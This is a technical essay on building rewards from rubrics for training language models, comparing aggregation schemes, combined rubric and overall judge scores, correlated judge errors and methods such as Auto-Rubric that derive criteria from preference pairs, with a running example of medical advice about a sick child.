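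*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents GEAR, a gentler method that uses dependency-aware aggregation. A language model maps which criteria depend on which, and a criterion keeps only part of its credit if its prerequisite is unmet. Suppose the fluids and follow-up advice both depend strongly on the emergency referral. By default, GEAR keeps 20% of the credit for a strong dependency, so each is worth 0.06 to answer A instead of 0.3. A's score drops to 0.51, just below B's.

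On 500 HealthBench questions, a policy trained with GEAR scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum and 54.6 for a strict version in which an unmet prerequisite removed all the credit. Lv and colleagues suggest that strict rules remove valid credit whenever the judge makes a mistake. These results are some evidence against all-or-nothing rules, although the scores measure only coverage.

### Faulty sums or missing criteria

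Missing criteria probably didn't cause the whole problem, because plain grouping added no requirement to the rubric and still regained 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness. Plain grouping is also the cleanest test of aggregation, since implicit aggregation and ProRubric change what the judge looks for as well as how it combines the verdicts. Implicit aggregation lets the judge consider things outside the rubric, and ProRubric's failure clauses add new requirements.

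But most of the loss remained under every method, and the researchers themselves trace part of it to gaps in the rubrics. No criterion forbids burying the key decision under unrequested material, for example. They also ran an experiment that speaks directly to the dispute, adding one general criterion to every rubric, which asks the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking:

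| Reward | Appropriateness, original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Implicit | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The extra criterion added 8.2 points under additive aggregation, almost as much as grouping did. It added another six or seven on top of a better aggregation method. So both explanations can be true, and their effects largely add up. Implicit aggregation with the extra criterion recovered nearly two thirds of the original loss without reducing coverage.

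The 8.2 points probably overstate what a better rubric would achieve in general. The new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so the policy was in effect trained on what the test measures. The training judge also applied the criterion badly. It marked the untrained model's answers as failing 54% of the time. Deleting an answer's key sentence raised this rate only to 57%, while adding rubric terms raised it to 82%. The criterion seems to have worked mainly by discouraging long answers.

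Zhu and colleagues offer further evidence that the range of verdicts a judge can give matters even when the reward is a plain average. Their judge can mark a criterion correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), whereas a yes-or-no judge treats an omission and a false statement alike. With the same criteria, this change raised the HealthBench-Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4. Correct points can still offset false ones, however. Over three criteria, an answer with two correct points and one false one averages 1/3, the same as an answer with one correct point and two omissions.

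The two explanations also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Lv and colleagues wrote the dependencies into the criteria, so that a rubric might credit advice about fluids only if the answer also advises taking the child to hospital, and then added up the points as usual. Across three benchmarks and two policies, this raised the average score from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR reached 73.3 with the original wording. A developer can therefore put the same clinical knowledge into the rubric's wording or into the way its points are combined. Neither approach helps with a fault that nobody anticipated, such as the invented drug dose.

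## Adding an independent overall score to the rubric score

A judge who scores the whole answer without the rubric might catch faults that nobody anticipated, so a developer can include that score in the reward alongside the rubric score. Weng and colleagues, at Fudan University and China Telecom, published a version of this design in May 2026.

### Three scores in one reward

Before training starts, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt. A smaller model picks out any requirements that code can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, and turns them into short programs. During training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judges each criterion as met, partly met or unmet. In a separate call, the same model reads the question and the answer without the rubric, writes a short explanation and gives a score from 0 to 10. It is instructed to consider helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, but need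 not consider depth or detail.

The reward is a weighted average of the three scores:

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

Here $s_r$ is the rubric score, $s_c$ is the share of code checks that the answer passes, $s_g$ is the overall score divided by 10, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the overall score. If a prompt has nothing for code to check, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1 + \alpha$.

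The parent's question about the child who is hard to wake contains no such requirements. Suppose the judge model gives answer A an overall score of 4 and answer B an 8. The rewards are then

$$R_A = \frac{0.67 + 0.4\alpha}{1 + \alpha}, \qquad R_B = \frac{0.57 + 0.8\alpha}{1 + \alpha}$$

B trails by 0.10 on the rubric and leads by 0.4 on the overall score, so it wins when $0.4\alpha > 0.10$, or $\alpha > 0.25$.

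Weng and colleagues lower $\alpha$ linearly from 1 at the start of training to 0 at step 800. In the example, the reward would favor B until $\alpha$ reaches 0.25 at step 600, and A after that. They reason that early answers differ a lot in helpfulness and coherence, which an overall score captures well, while later answers are so similar that only the rubric and the code can separate them. That makes sense for small differences in quality. But the schedule also phases out the overall score when it reflects something serious, and Weng and colleagues didn't compare the schedule with any alternative, such as a constant weight.

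### Better at ranking than at training

The combination works well for ranking finished answers. Weng and colleagues tested it on RewardBench v2, with $\alpha$ fixed at 1 and two different judge models:

| Score used to rank answers | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 72.2 |
| Overall score only | 80.0 | 66.3 |
| Rubric and overall score | 84.7 | 76.5 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 85.1 | 78.1 |

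With either judge, the two scores together beat the better single score by more than four points. The weaker judge did better with the rubric and the stronger one without it, which fits the earlier finding that rubrics help small judges most. The other scores also make up for most of the loss from a weaker rubric. When an open model replaced GPT-5 as the rubric writer, the rubric-only result fell by 2.0 points, but the full combination fell by only 0.6.

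Some of this gain might have nothing to do with rubrics. The judge model samples its output at random, so its scores vary between calls, and averaging any two noisy scores tends to give a better one. Weng and colleagues scored the same 16 answers to each of 100 prompts with checkable constraints ten times, without the code checks, and answers switched between above and below their group's average at a measured rate of 18.6%. They don't report results for an average of two overall scores, which would have been a useful comparison.

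In training, the benefit nearly disappears. Weng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with different versions of the reward and kept everything else the same:

| Reward during training | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
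| Rubric, overall score and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

Adding the overall score to the rubric score raised the average by 0.6 points. On each benchmark, the improvement was about as large as the variation between runs, so the true effect could be zero.

The decaying weight is an obvious possible cause. In the version without code, the overall score makes up half of the reward at the start, a third at step 400 and none at the end, but it made up half throughout the ranking test. The answers are also harder to tell apart because they all come from one policy. A score out of 10 may not separate 16 similar answers.

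The choice of benchmarks probably matters too. IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like length and format. Overall scores are least reliable for such instructions, and code checks, which added 2.1 points, are most useful. Weng and colleagues also tested their full reward on Arena-Hard and a creative writing benchmark. Either would have been a fairer test of the overall score, but they left both out of this comparison. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but repeating it with $\alpha$ held at 1 would at least show how much the decay matters.

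A score that ranks answers more accurately evidently isn't always a better training reward. The overall score alone ranked answers more accurately than the rubric alone, but training with it raised the WritingBench score to only 53.2, compared with 57.9 for the rubric.

The full reward clearly improves models. Across four policies, it raised the average on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. Weng and colleagues also asked three people to compare 150 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter policy before and after training with the full reward. The majority preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of pairs and the untrained one in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. The three were ordinary users recruited internally, not experts, and they saw no answers from a policy trained on the rubric alone. So no human has checked whether adding the overall score works better than the rubric alone, and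 no one has compared the model that gives both scores with professionals on this task.

### Keeping only what the rubric doesn't explain

Weng and colleagues also trained the policy with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on preference pairs. The resulting policy scored 58.7 on WritingBench, slightly above the one trained with the rubric and overall score together, but its IFEval score fell by a point. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) uses the same reward model as its holistic signal and combines it with a rubric in a more elaborate way.

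In work published in October 2026, they had GPT-5.4 sort the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety. When they trained a policy on the total rubric score, the total kept rising while the scores on criteria about conciseness fell. Gains on some criteria could make up for losses on others, which favored dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria.

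Their first remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), weights all dimensions equally, so one with two criteria counts as much as one with twelve. It calculates a separate score for each dimension, rescales it within the group as GRPO does with the whole reward, and averages the results. Late in training, FRDA scored 72.46 on Arena-Hard, compared with 67.41 for the ordinary rubric score, and by the last step its answers were 13% shorter. Without the rescaling, averaging the dimension scores gave only 64.76, because dimensions with widely varying scores dominated the average.

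FRDA can't balance a dimension that the rubric lacks, and a typical rubric covered only two to five of the five dimensions. Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC) tries to fill the gap with the preference score. Since that score partly measures the same things as the rubric, adding it directly would reward those things twice. RSDC therefore uses regression to predict the preference score from the rubric scores, and keeps only the difference between the actual score and the prediction:

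$$u = \frac{p - \sum_d \beta_d a_d}{\tau}$$

Here $p$ is the answer's preference score and $a_d$ is its score on rubric dimension $d$, both measured in standard deviations from the group's average. The coefficients $\beta_d$ come from the regression, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the residual. Dividing by $\tau$ puts $u$ on the same scale as the other dimensions. RSDC then gives $u$ the same weight as each of them and also removes the overlap among the rubric dimensions.

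Suppose the rubric has one dimension, and answers that score one standard deviation higher on it tend to score 0.6 higher on preference. In a group of two answers, A scores +1 on the rubric and −1 on preference, and B scores the reverse. Adding the two scores gives 0 for both answers. Under RSDC, the rubric predicts a preference score of +0.6 for A, but its actual score is −1, a difference of −1.6. Dividing by $\tau$, which is 0.8 here, gives −2. A's total is then 1 − 2 = −1 and B's is +1, so B ranks higher.

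This looks like a way of finding hidden information, but it is also just a different set of weights. In the example, the total is

$$a + \frac{p - 0.6a}{0.8} = 0.25a + 1.25p$$

so the preference score counts five times as much as the rubric score. If the two were more strongly related, with 0.8 in place of 0.6, the rubric's weight would even become negative. With several dimensions the algebra is messier, but the result is still a weighted sum, and the preference score gets more weight the better the rubric predicts it.

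Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each reward, using GPT-4.1 mini to judge the rubric criteria. These are the average Arena-Hard scores over the last third of training:

| Reward during training | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.75 |
| Rubric only | 67.41 |
| Preference score only | 77.08 |
| Rubric plus preference score | 78.12 |
| FRDA with preference as an extra dimension | 78.13 |
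| RSDC | 79.58 |

Most of the performance came from the preference score. Adding the rubric to it gained about one point, and RSDC gained another point and a half. Xia and colleagues attribute RSDC's gain to removing the overlap, but RSDC also shifts weight toward the preference score, which was by far the better signal on this benchmark. A plain sum with a heavier weight on preference might do equally well, but they didn't test one. They also give no margin of error for these differences.

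Arena-Hard suits the preference score because a language model compares whole answers to decide the results, which is close to what the reward model learned to predict. The ranking could well be different on a benchmark of strict instructions. No human experts checked the answers, and Xia and colleagues tested RSDC only on chat because they found no ready-made preference models for medicine or science.

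It's also unclear what the leftover part contains. It could include the physician's objection to an invented drug dose, but also the reward model's bias toward long or heavily formatted answers, if the rubric doesn't cover length and formatting. If the rubric already predicts the preference score almost perfectly, the leftover part is mostly noise, and RSDC scales it up to the same weight as factual reliability.

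### When a second score helps

Economists studied the same problem long before language models, because they often want to combine two forecasts of the same quantity. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, credits the solution to Bates and Granger in 1969.

Suppose the rubric score and the overall score both measure an answer's true quality on the same scale, and neither is too high or too low on average. Their errors have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $r$. If the rubric gets weight $w$ and the overall score gets $1 - w$, the combined error has variance

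$$V(w) = w^2 s_1^2 + (1-w)^2 s_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\, r s_1 s_2$$

The last term is the cost of shared mistakes. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$w^* = \frac{s_2^2 - r s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2}$$

Suppose the rubric's typical error is twice as large as that of the overall score, so $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$. The overall score alone has an error variance of 1, and the combinations do as follows:

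| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the rubric | Variance at the best weight | Variance at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

When the errors are uncorrelated, even a rubric this inaccurate should get a fifth of the weight, which cuts the variance by 20%. At a correlation of 0.5, the rubric adds nothing. In all three rows, equal weighting is worse than dropping the rubric. In general, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues point out in *The forecast combination puzzle* that both scores should get a positive weight only if the correlation between their errors is below the smaller error divided by the larger one.

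If the two scores are equally accurate, the best weight is one half, whatever the correlation $r$ between their errors. Averaging them multiplies the error variance by $(1 + r)/2$, so the variance halves if the errors are unrelated and stays the same if they are identical. Weng and colleagues' ranking results seem to fit this case, since the two scores had similar accuracy. The combination was clearly better than either score, so their errors can't have been identical.

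Without code checks, the rubric's weight in Weng and colleagues' formula is $1/(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha = 1$ weights the rubric and the overall score equally, and $\alpha = 4$ gives the rubric a weight of 0.2. Letting $\alpha$ fall to 0 moves all the weight to the rubric, which is right only if the overall score becomes nearly useless for telling the policy's later answers apart.

A developer could estimate the best weight by having experts score a sample of answers, but the estimate would be rough. With $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, suppose the correlation estimated from 100 expert scores is 0.2. The true value could easily be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, so the best rubric weight could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.06. Forecasters have repeatedly found that weights calculated this way do worse than a simple average. Claeskens and colleagues explain that uncertainty in the weights adds error to the combination,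 which can exceed the benefit of better weights. When two scores seem about equally accurate, a developer should probably average them. When one is much worse, the table shows how much accuracy averaging can lose.

The formula also doesn't account for reward hacking. A score with small errors on ordinary answers may still be easy to exploit, in which case it should get less weight than the formula gives it.

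### Two scores from one model

Weng and colleagues call their overall score independent because the judge model gives it without access to the rubric, but its errors aren't independent of those in the rubric score, because the same model gives both. If Qwen3.5 hasn't learned the correct dose of a drug, it will miss an invented dose whether it grades the answer one criterion at a time or as a whole. The overall score can help catch faults that the rubric omits, but only if the model can detect them.

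How strongly the errors of such scores are correlated is an open question, and the evidence from related cases is mixed. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked five small open models to choose between pairs of answers. Each model did this in two ways, once by comparing the answers directly and once by rating each answer from 1 to 5. Across the resulting ten judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. At that level, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones:

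$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

One model judging by the two methods did not consistently make more similar errors than two different models did. The correlation between errors was 0.08 lower for the single model on RewardBench but 0.19 higher on UltraFeedback. So changing the form of the question can produce a fairly different set of mistakes. However, under both methods the model gave an overall preference without using a rubric.

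More capable judges shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which chose the better answer in 91–93% of RewardBench pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports stronger correlations among models that are more accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. These figures come from right-or-wrong verdicts, so they are only a rough guide to the errors of numerical scores. But if the errors of the rubric and overall scores had a correlation of 0.56, a rubric score with twice the typical error of the overall score should get no weight.

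Judgments of individual criteria show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. When Jev was confidently wrong about a criterion, language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Having a standard language-model judge decide the criteria Jev was least certain about gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the certainty cut-offs chosen in hindsight.

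Halo effects are another source of shared errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly each of twelve judge models' scores for separate essay traits correlated after controlling for the essay's overall quality. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across models. An inflated impression of an answer would presumably raise both the overall score and the rubric score.

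Using another model for the overall score, as Xia and colleagues did when they paired GPT-4.1 mini with a separate reward model, might reduce the overlap. Choosing a model from a different company is not enough, since Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three models from Google. Errors were least correlated between leading models and small open ones, at only 0.07 on RewardBench. But the small models made too many errors for their independence to help much. When five of them were added to a panel of six leading models, the majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

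Code checks come closest to the ideal second signal, because a program that counts words makes almost no mistakes and doesn't share the judge model's errors. On the 100 prompts with checkable constraints, adding code checks raised the share of top-ranked answers that met every constraint from 48.0% to 69.5%. But code can't check whether a child needs a hospital. A physician's verdict is probably the signal with the most independent errors for that question. Even a hundred such verdicts on answers that already have a rubric score and an overall score would show roughly how often both scores are wrong together.

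## Extracting criteria from preference pairs: Auto-Rubric

A hundred verdicts from physicians would be too few to train a reward model, but they might be enough to write a rubric. Each verdict records only which answer was better, so someone has to work out which criteria would lead to the same choices. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang et al., 2025) uses a language model to do this from about 70 preference pairs, without training any model. Other researchers call this method Auto-Rubric.

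### Proposing and testing criteria

Qwen3-32B reads a question, two answers and the label marking the better one, and proposes criteria that explain the label. A judge model then ranks the two answers by those criteria without seeing the label. If the judge gets the order wrong, Qwen3-32B receives feedback on the failure and revises its criteria, up to ten times.

Suppose the label in the sick child example favors B and the first proposed criterion is "gives complete advice". Using it, the judge would probably pick A, which covers more, so the criterion would fail. Both criteria suggested earlier for this pair, the referral to emergency care and "keeps the answer brief", would pass.

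The criteria as first proposed recovered 86.1% of the labels in HelpSteer3, and revision raised this to 95.8%. These figures are weak evidence that the criteria are right. A judge choosing at random would match the label at least once in ten attempts for 99.9% of pairs, and a capable judge can pick the better answer while ignoring the criteria.

The finished rubric's performance on new answers is more informative. When Qwen3-32B revised its proposals without testing them against the label, the final rubric scored 82.0% on RewardBench v2 and 85.8% on RM-Bench, another test of judges. With the label test, it scored 82.3% and 88.1%, a clear improvement only on RM-Bench.

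### Compressing the pool

Different pairs often produce nearly the same criterion, such as "is accurate" and "avoids factual errors". To remove the repetition, Auto-Rubric converts each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then looks for the set of criteria with the highest "coding rate":

$$C(R) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\,E_R^\top E_R\right)$$

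Here $R$ is a set of $|R|$ criteria, the columns of $E_R$ are their embeddings, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, set to 0.5. The matrix $E_R^\top E_R$ holds the similarity between every two criteria, and the determinant is larger when the embeddings point in different directions. If each embedding has length 1 and the logarithm is natural, the formula gives these values:

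| Set of criteria | Coding rate |
|---|---|
| One criterion | 0.80 |
| Two with the same meaning | 0.80 |
| Two that are similar (similarity 0.8) | 0.93 |
| Two that are unrelated | 1.10 |
| Two that are unrelated, plus a copy of one | 1.07 |

Checking every possible set would take too long, so the system adds one criterion at a time, always the one that raises the rate most:

$$r_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{r}\left[\,C(R \cup \{r\}) - C(R)\,\right]$$

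Auto-Rubric works through the preference pairs in batches of ten and stops when two batches in a row add too little to the set of criteria. On HelpSteer3, it stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria. A language model then grouped these into five dimensions, each with a few specific checks. The dimensions are factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity and structure, comprehensive coverage, and fidelity to tone and context.

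Xie and colleagues take the early stop as a sign that a small set of criteria governs human preferences. But the formula makes the gains shrink whatever the criteria are. With embeddings of length 1, the rate cannot exceed 2, and 60 completely unrelated criteria would already reach 1.94.

The selection rule also does not use the labels. An unusual criterion can raise the rate as much whether or not it is correct, so only the earlier test on a single pair protects against bad criteria. The rule still outperformed random selection on RewardBench v2, 82.3% to 79.1%.

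The five dimensions are much more general than the criteria for the sick child. One check is to verify names and numbers, which could expose the invented drug dose that the original rubric missed. No check mentions emergencies, though, so the judge has to recognize without the rubric's help that a child who is hard to wake needs a hospital. Removing clarity and structure lowered accuracy on new pairs by 7.1 points, compared with 4.4 for removing factual accuracy. Putting clarity and structure ahead of factual accuracy may reflect what people like in everyday chat, but it would be worrying in medical advice.

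### Results against trained reward models

Auto-Rubric's best-known result compares 70 preference pairs with the 26 million behind a Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B:

| Judge or reward model | RewardBench v2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 74.4 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with Auto-Rubric | 80.9 | 84.6 |
| Skywork reward model, Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.0 |
| Skywork reward model, Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5 | 90.9 |

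The rubric clearly helps, but the comparison exaggerates how much the 70 pairs contributed. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B already nearly matched the first reward model's average score, so most of its ability came from its earlier training. On RewardBench v2, the judge also voted ten times on each question. The stronger Skywork model still scored much higher, and a human-written prompt for the Arena-Hard benchmark beat Auto-Rubric on RewardBench v2 with two of the larger Qwen3 judges.

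For the training test, Xie and colleagues had a judge use the rubric to label pairs of answers to real users' prompts, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the labels with DPO. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 51.3 to 54.2, slightly below the 55.1 from training with a Skywork reward model. After adjustment for length and formatting, its score rose from 42.8 to 57.0, compared with 50.3 for Skywork. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted scores were almost equal, at 42.2 with the rubric and 41.5 with Skywork. This is encouraging evidence that the gains didn't come only from longer answers. But language models judged the answers on both benchmarks, and the Skywork results came from another team's experiments, so differences in the training setup may explain some of the gap.

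### Whose preferences the criteria describe

Xie and colleagues extracted one rubric from HelpSteer3, which people labeled, and another from UltraFeedback, whose labels are based on GPT-4 scores. Qwen3-8B had almost the same average accuracy with each rubric, 84.6% and 84.4%. Xie and colleagues treat this as a sign of robustness, but it also means the benchmarks barely distinguish a rubric based on human choices from one based on a model's choices. Neither dataset can show whether the method captures what a physician or lawyer knows, because the UltraFeedback scores came from a model and the HelpSteer3 pairs came from general conversation.

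In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians relabel each of 7,034 medical pairs from public preference data. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, which means two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Physicians agreed with the original users' labels only 60% to 64% of the time.

GPT-5.1 then drafted criteria to explain the majority choice. One physician corrected the draft and a second checked the result, repeating this until they agreed. They accepted 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round. The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours and cost about $15,000. At roughly $2 per pair this is cheap, but five and a half minutes per pair leaves little time to consider what a draft has missed.

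Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on both versions of the rubrics, with Qwen3-32B as the judge:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench-Hard | Safety and ethics (LLMEval-Med) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 |

The physicians' revisions added 4.1 points on HealthBench but lowered the safety score by 3.6. The drafts already reflected the physicians' choices, so this comparison measures only the effect of their edits. Training on criteria drafted from the original users' labels would have shown how much the physicians' comparisons contributed, but this was not tested. HealthBench scores also depend mainly on coverage, and earlier experiments showed that coverage can rise while advice becomes less appropriate.

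Lyu and colleagues also grouped similar criteria from the revised rubrics and worked with physicians to turn them into 119 general principles. GPT-5.1 used the relevant principles to write a new rubric for each question. Training on these rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 51.1, so condensing the criteria caused no measurable loss on that benchmark. Applying the principles to another 16,872 questions, without physician review of each rubric, raised the score to 52.9.

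In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of long research reports from 16 people with at least a master's degree. They used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes a rubric for each question, and its rubrics matched the annotators' choices on 65.7% of new pairs. The annotators agreed with each other on 71.4% of pairs, so there wasn't much room for improvement. But the reports covered subjects from law to health, and the annotators were not necessarily specialists in the subjects they judged.

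### Other routes from judgments to criteria

The main precursor of Auto-Rubric is *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024). In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a short list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse problem is to find a list that reproduces a given set of choices between pairs of answers. A language model proposes principles for each pair, and the system groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the system ranks the principles by how many choices they get right minus how many they get wrong.

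Testing a principle on all the pairs guards against flukes much better than testing it only on the pair that inspired it. Findeis and colleagues also tested their method on 30 artificial pairs labelled by three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry, and it often found principles close to those rules. On real human choices with every label reversed, a GPT-4o judge agreed with 27% of the reversed labels by default and with 66% when it followed principles learned from 65 pairs. The principles must therefore have carried information from the labels, since the judge's own preferences mostly went against them.

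Auto-Rubric's extra steps improve on this only modestly. Xie and colleagues tested both methods with six judge models, and Auto-Rubric averaged higher with five. Its lead was about three points with GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, but less than 0.2 points with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses contrasts between answers to produce rubrics on a much larger scale. A language model compares a preferred answer with a rejected one and writes "hard rules", which come from the user's explicit instructions, and "principles", which describe broader qualities. The system discards any rubric that doesn't lead a judge to the original preference label. It then trains one model to write rubrics from the question alone and another to apply them. The trained pair, both based on Qwen3-8B, averaged 70.1% on tests of judging, compared with 57.7% for the same model without this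 training.

Using these judgments to train a 7-billion-parameter policy raised its HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8. But the rankings of medical and scientific answers that the rubrics were meant to explain came from reward models, not clinicians. The criteria can therefore reproduce the reward models' tendencies in written form.

The rubrics in such datasets may also be longer than necessary. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that randomly removing up to three criteria from each rubric in the training data lowered the retrained reward model's accuracy by at most 0.42 points. The paper concludes that many criteria are redundant, but a judge whose decisions depend little on its rubric would produce the same result.

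Their own system first describes the strengths and faults of each answer, quoting the passage that supports each point, then writes a short rubric from the differences. After the system was trained on 3,000 examples, an ordinary Qwen3-8B judge using its rubrics averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 81.4% for the best conventional reward model tested. However, the system sees both answers before it writes the rubric, which raises the same doubt as with OpenRS.

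### Learning how each person weighs fixed criteria

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, start from the other end. They write the questions themselves and learn how each person's overall rating depends on the answers. Their nine questions concern conversations about computer support, and cover qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations, plus overall satisfaction. A language model, GPT-3.5, estimates the probability of each possible answer to every question. A small neural network then turns these estimates into a prediction for a particular annotator $a$. Each of its two hidden layers has the form

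$$z = \sigma\big((W + W^{a})\,x\big)$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $W$ holds weights shared by all annotators, $W^{a}$ holds the adjustments for annotator $a$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Two annotators can therefore give the same answers about conciseness and citations but different overall ratings.

Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on ratings from 24 professional annotators. They tested it on 223 real conversations that 13 of those annotators had held and then rated. On a scale from 1 to 4, the network's typical error in predicting overall satisfaction was 0.42, compared with 0.90 for GPT-3.5's own overall rating and 0.82 for predicting the average every time. Without the personal adjustments, the network's error rose to 0.60.

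The predictions still correlated with the real ratings at only 0.35. When the network received the annotator's own answers to the eight specific questions, the correlation rose to 0.72. The questions therefore captured much of what determined satisfaction, and GPT-3.5 often answered them differently from the annotators. It was especially poor at judging redundancy and conciseness. A stronger judge model might close some of this gap.

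This design can't reveal a criterion that nobody thought to ask about, but it preserves disagreement between people, which Auto-Rubric and majority votes hide. The annotators were not specialists in a field such as medicine. Hashemi and colleagues did not use the predictions to train a policy, and they warn that the predictions could become less accurate once people or models write texts to score well on them.

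### Why many rubrics fit the same choices

Even a rubric that reproduces every choice may not contain the reasons for those choices. Suppose a system tries 1,000 random yes-or-no criteria on five preference pairs. Each criterion has an even chance of picking the preferred answer in each pair, so the expected number that fit all five is

$$1000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{5} \approx 31$$

With ten pairs, about one criterion would still fit by chance, but the expected number falls to 0.001 with 20 pairs. Real choices are noisier than this, so a system has to tolerate some mismatches and needs more pairs to rule out chance.

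Chance also matters when developers choose between whole rubrics. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results for five revised rubrics on 26 validation cases. The starting rubric agreed with the reference verdict in 17 cases and the best revision in 20. If all five revisions were only as good as the starting rubric, and their results varied independently, the best would still score nearly 20 on average. All five beat the starting rubric, which is better evidence that the revisions helped, but a new set of cases would give a fairer estimate of the gain.

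Adding more pairs does not solve the problem of features that merely accompany quality. If physicians always prefer the answer with a clear referral to hospital, and that answer is also the longer one in 90% of pairs, the criterion "is longer" matches about 90% of their choices, whether there are 100 pairs or 100,000. Out of 70 pairs, only about seven would help separate length from the referral, because both criteria favor the same answer in the other 63. If the two always went together, no number of pairs would separate them.

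Findeis and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in real data. Choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the human choices the principle applied to in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, another preference dataset. Choosing the answer with a numbered list matched 62% in Chatbot Arena and 72% in PRISM. Few people would give either as a reason for their choice. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

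Xie and colleagues repeated the whole Auto-Rubric procedure five times with different HelpSteer3 pairs. They got a different rubric each time, but the RewardBench v2 scores had a standard deviation of only 0.35 points with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The rubrics may have expressed the same ideas in different words. Either way, a stable score doesn't show that any one of them is the rubric the annotators had in mind.

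The difference matters most in training, where a policy can learn to write long answers that never mention a hospital, so length no longer predicts the referral. *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, which applies the method to images, describes the label test as only a "weak safeguard" against self-reinforcing errors. If the model that proposes criteria and the model that tests them are both biased toward long answers, a criterion that rewards length will pass the test.

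*C2* (2026) adds a check at the time of judging. It trains a judge on preference pairs to label each rubric "helpful" or "misleading", and to decide without the rubric when it labels it "misleading". This check could catch a rubric that would lead to a choice people rarely make. It would be less likely to catch one that rewards length, because the training pairs may also favor longer responses.

Better-chosen comparisons would help more. A developer could pad answer A, shorten answer B without removing the referral, and ask physicians to choose again. If they still prefer B, length can't be the reason. Ten such pairs would reveal more about the effect of length than thousands of ordinary ones, but the developer has to suspect length before creating them. Developers can also collect new pairs during training, when changes in the policy's behavior have begun to separate features that used to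 occur together.

A physician can remove "keeps the answer brief" from a written rubric, but reviewers will remove only the criteria that look wrong. They may miss "gives a thorough explanation," which sounds like good medical practice but could have entered the rubric because the preferred answers happened to be long.

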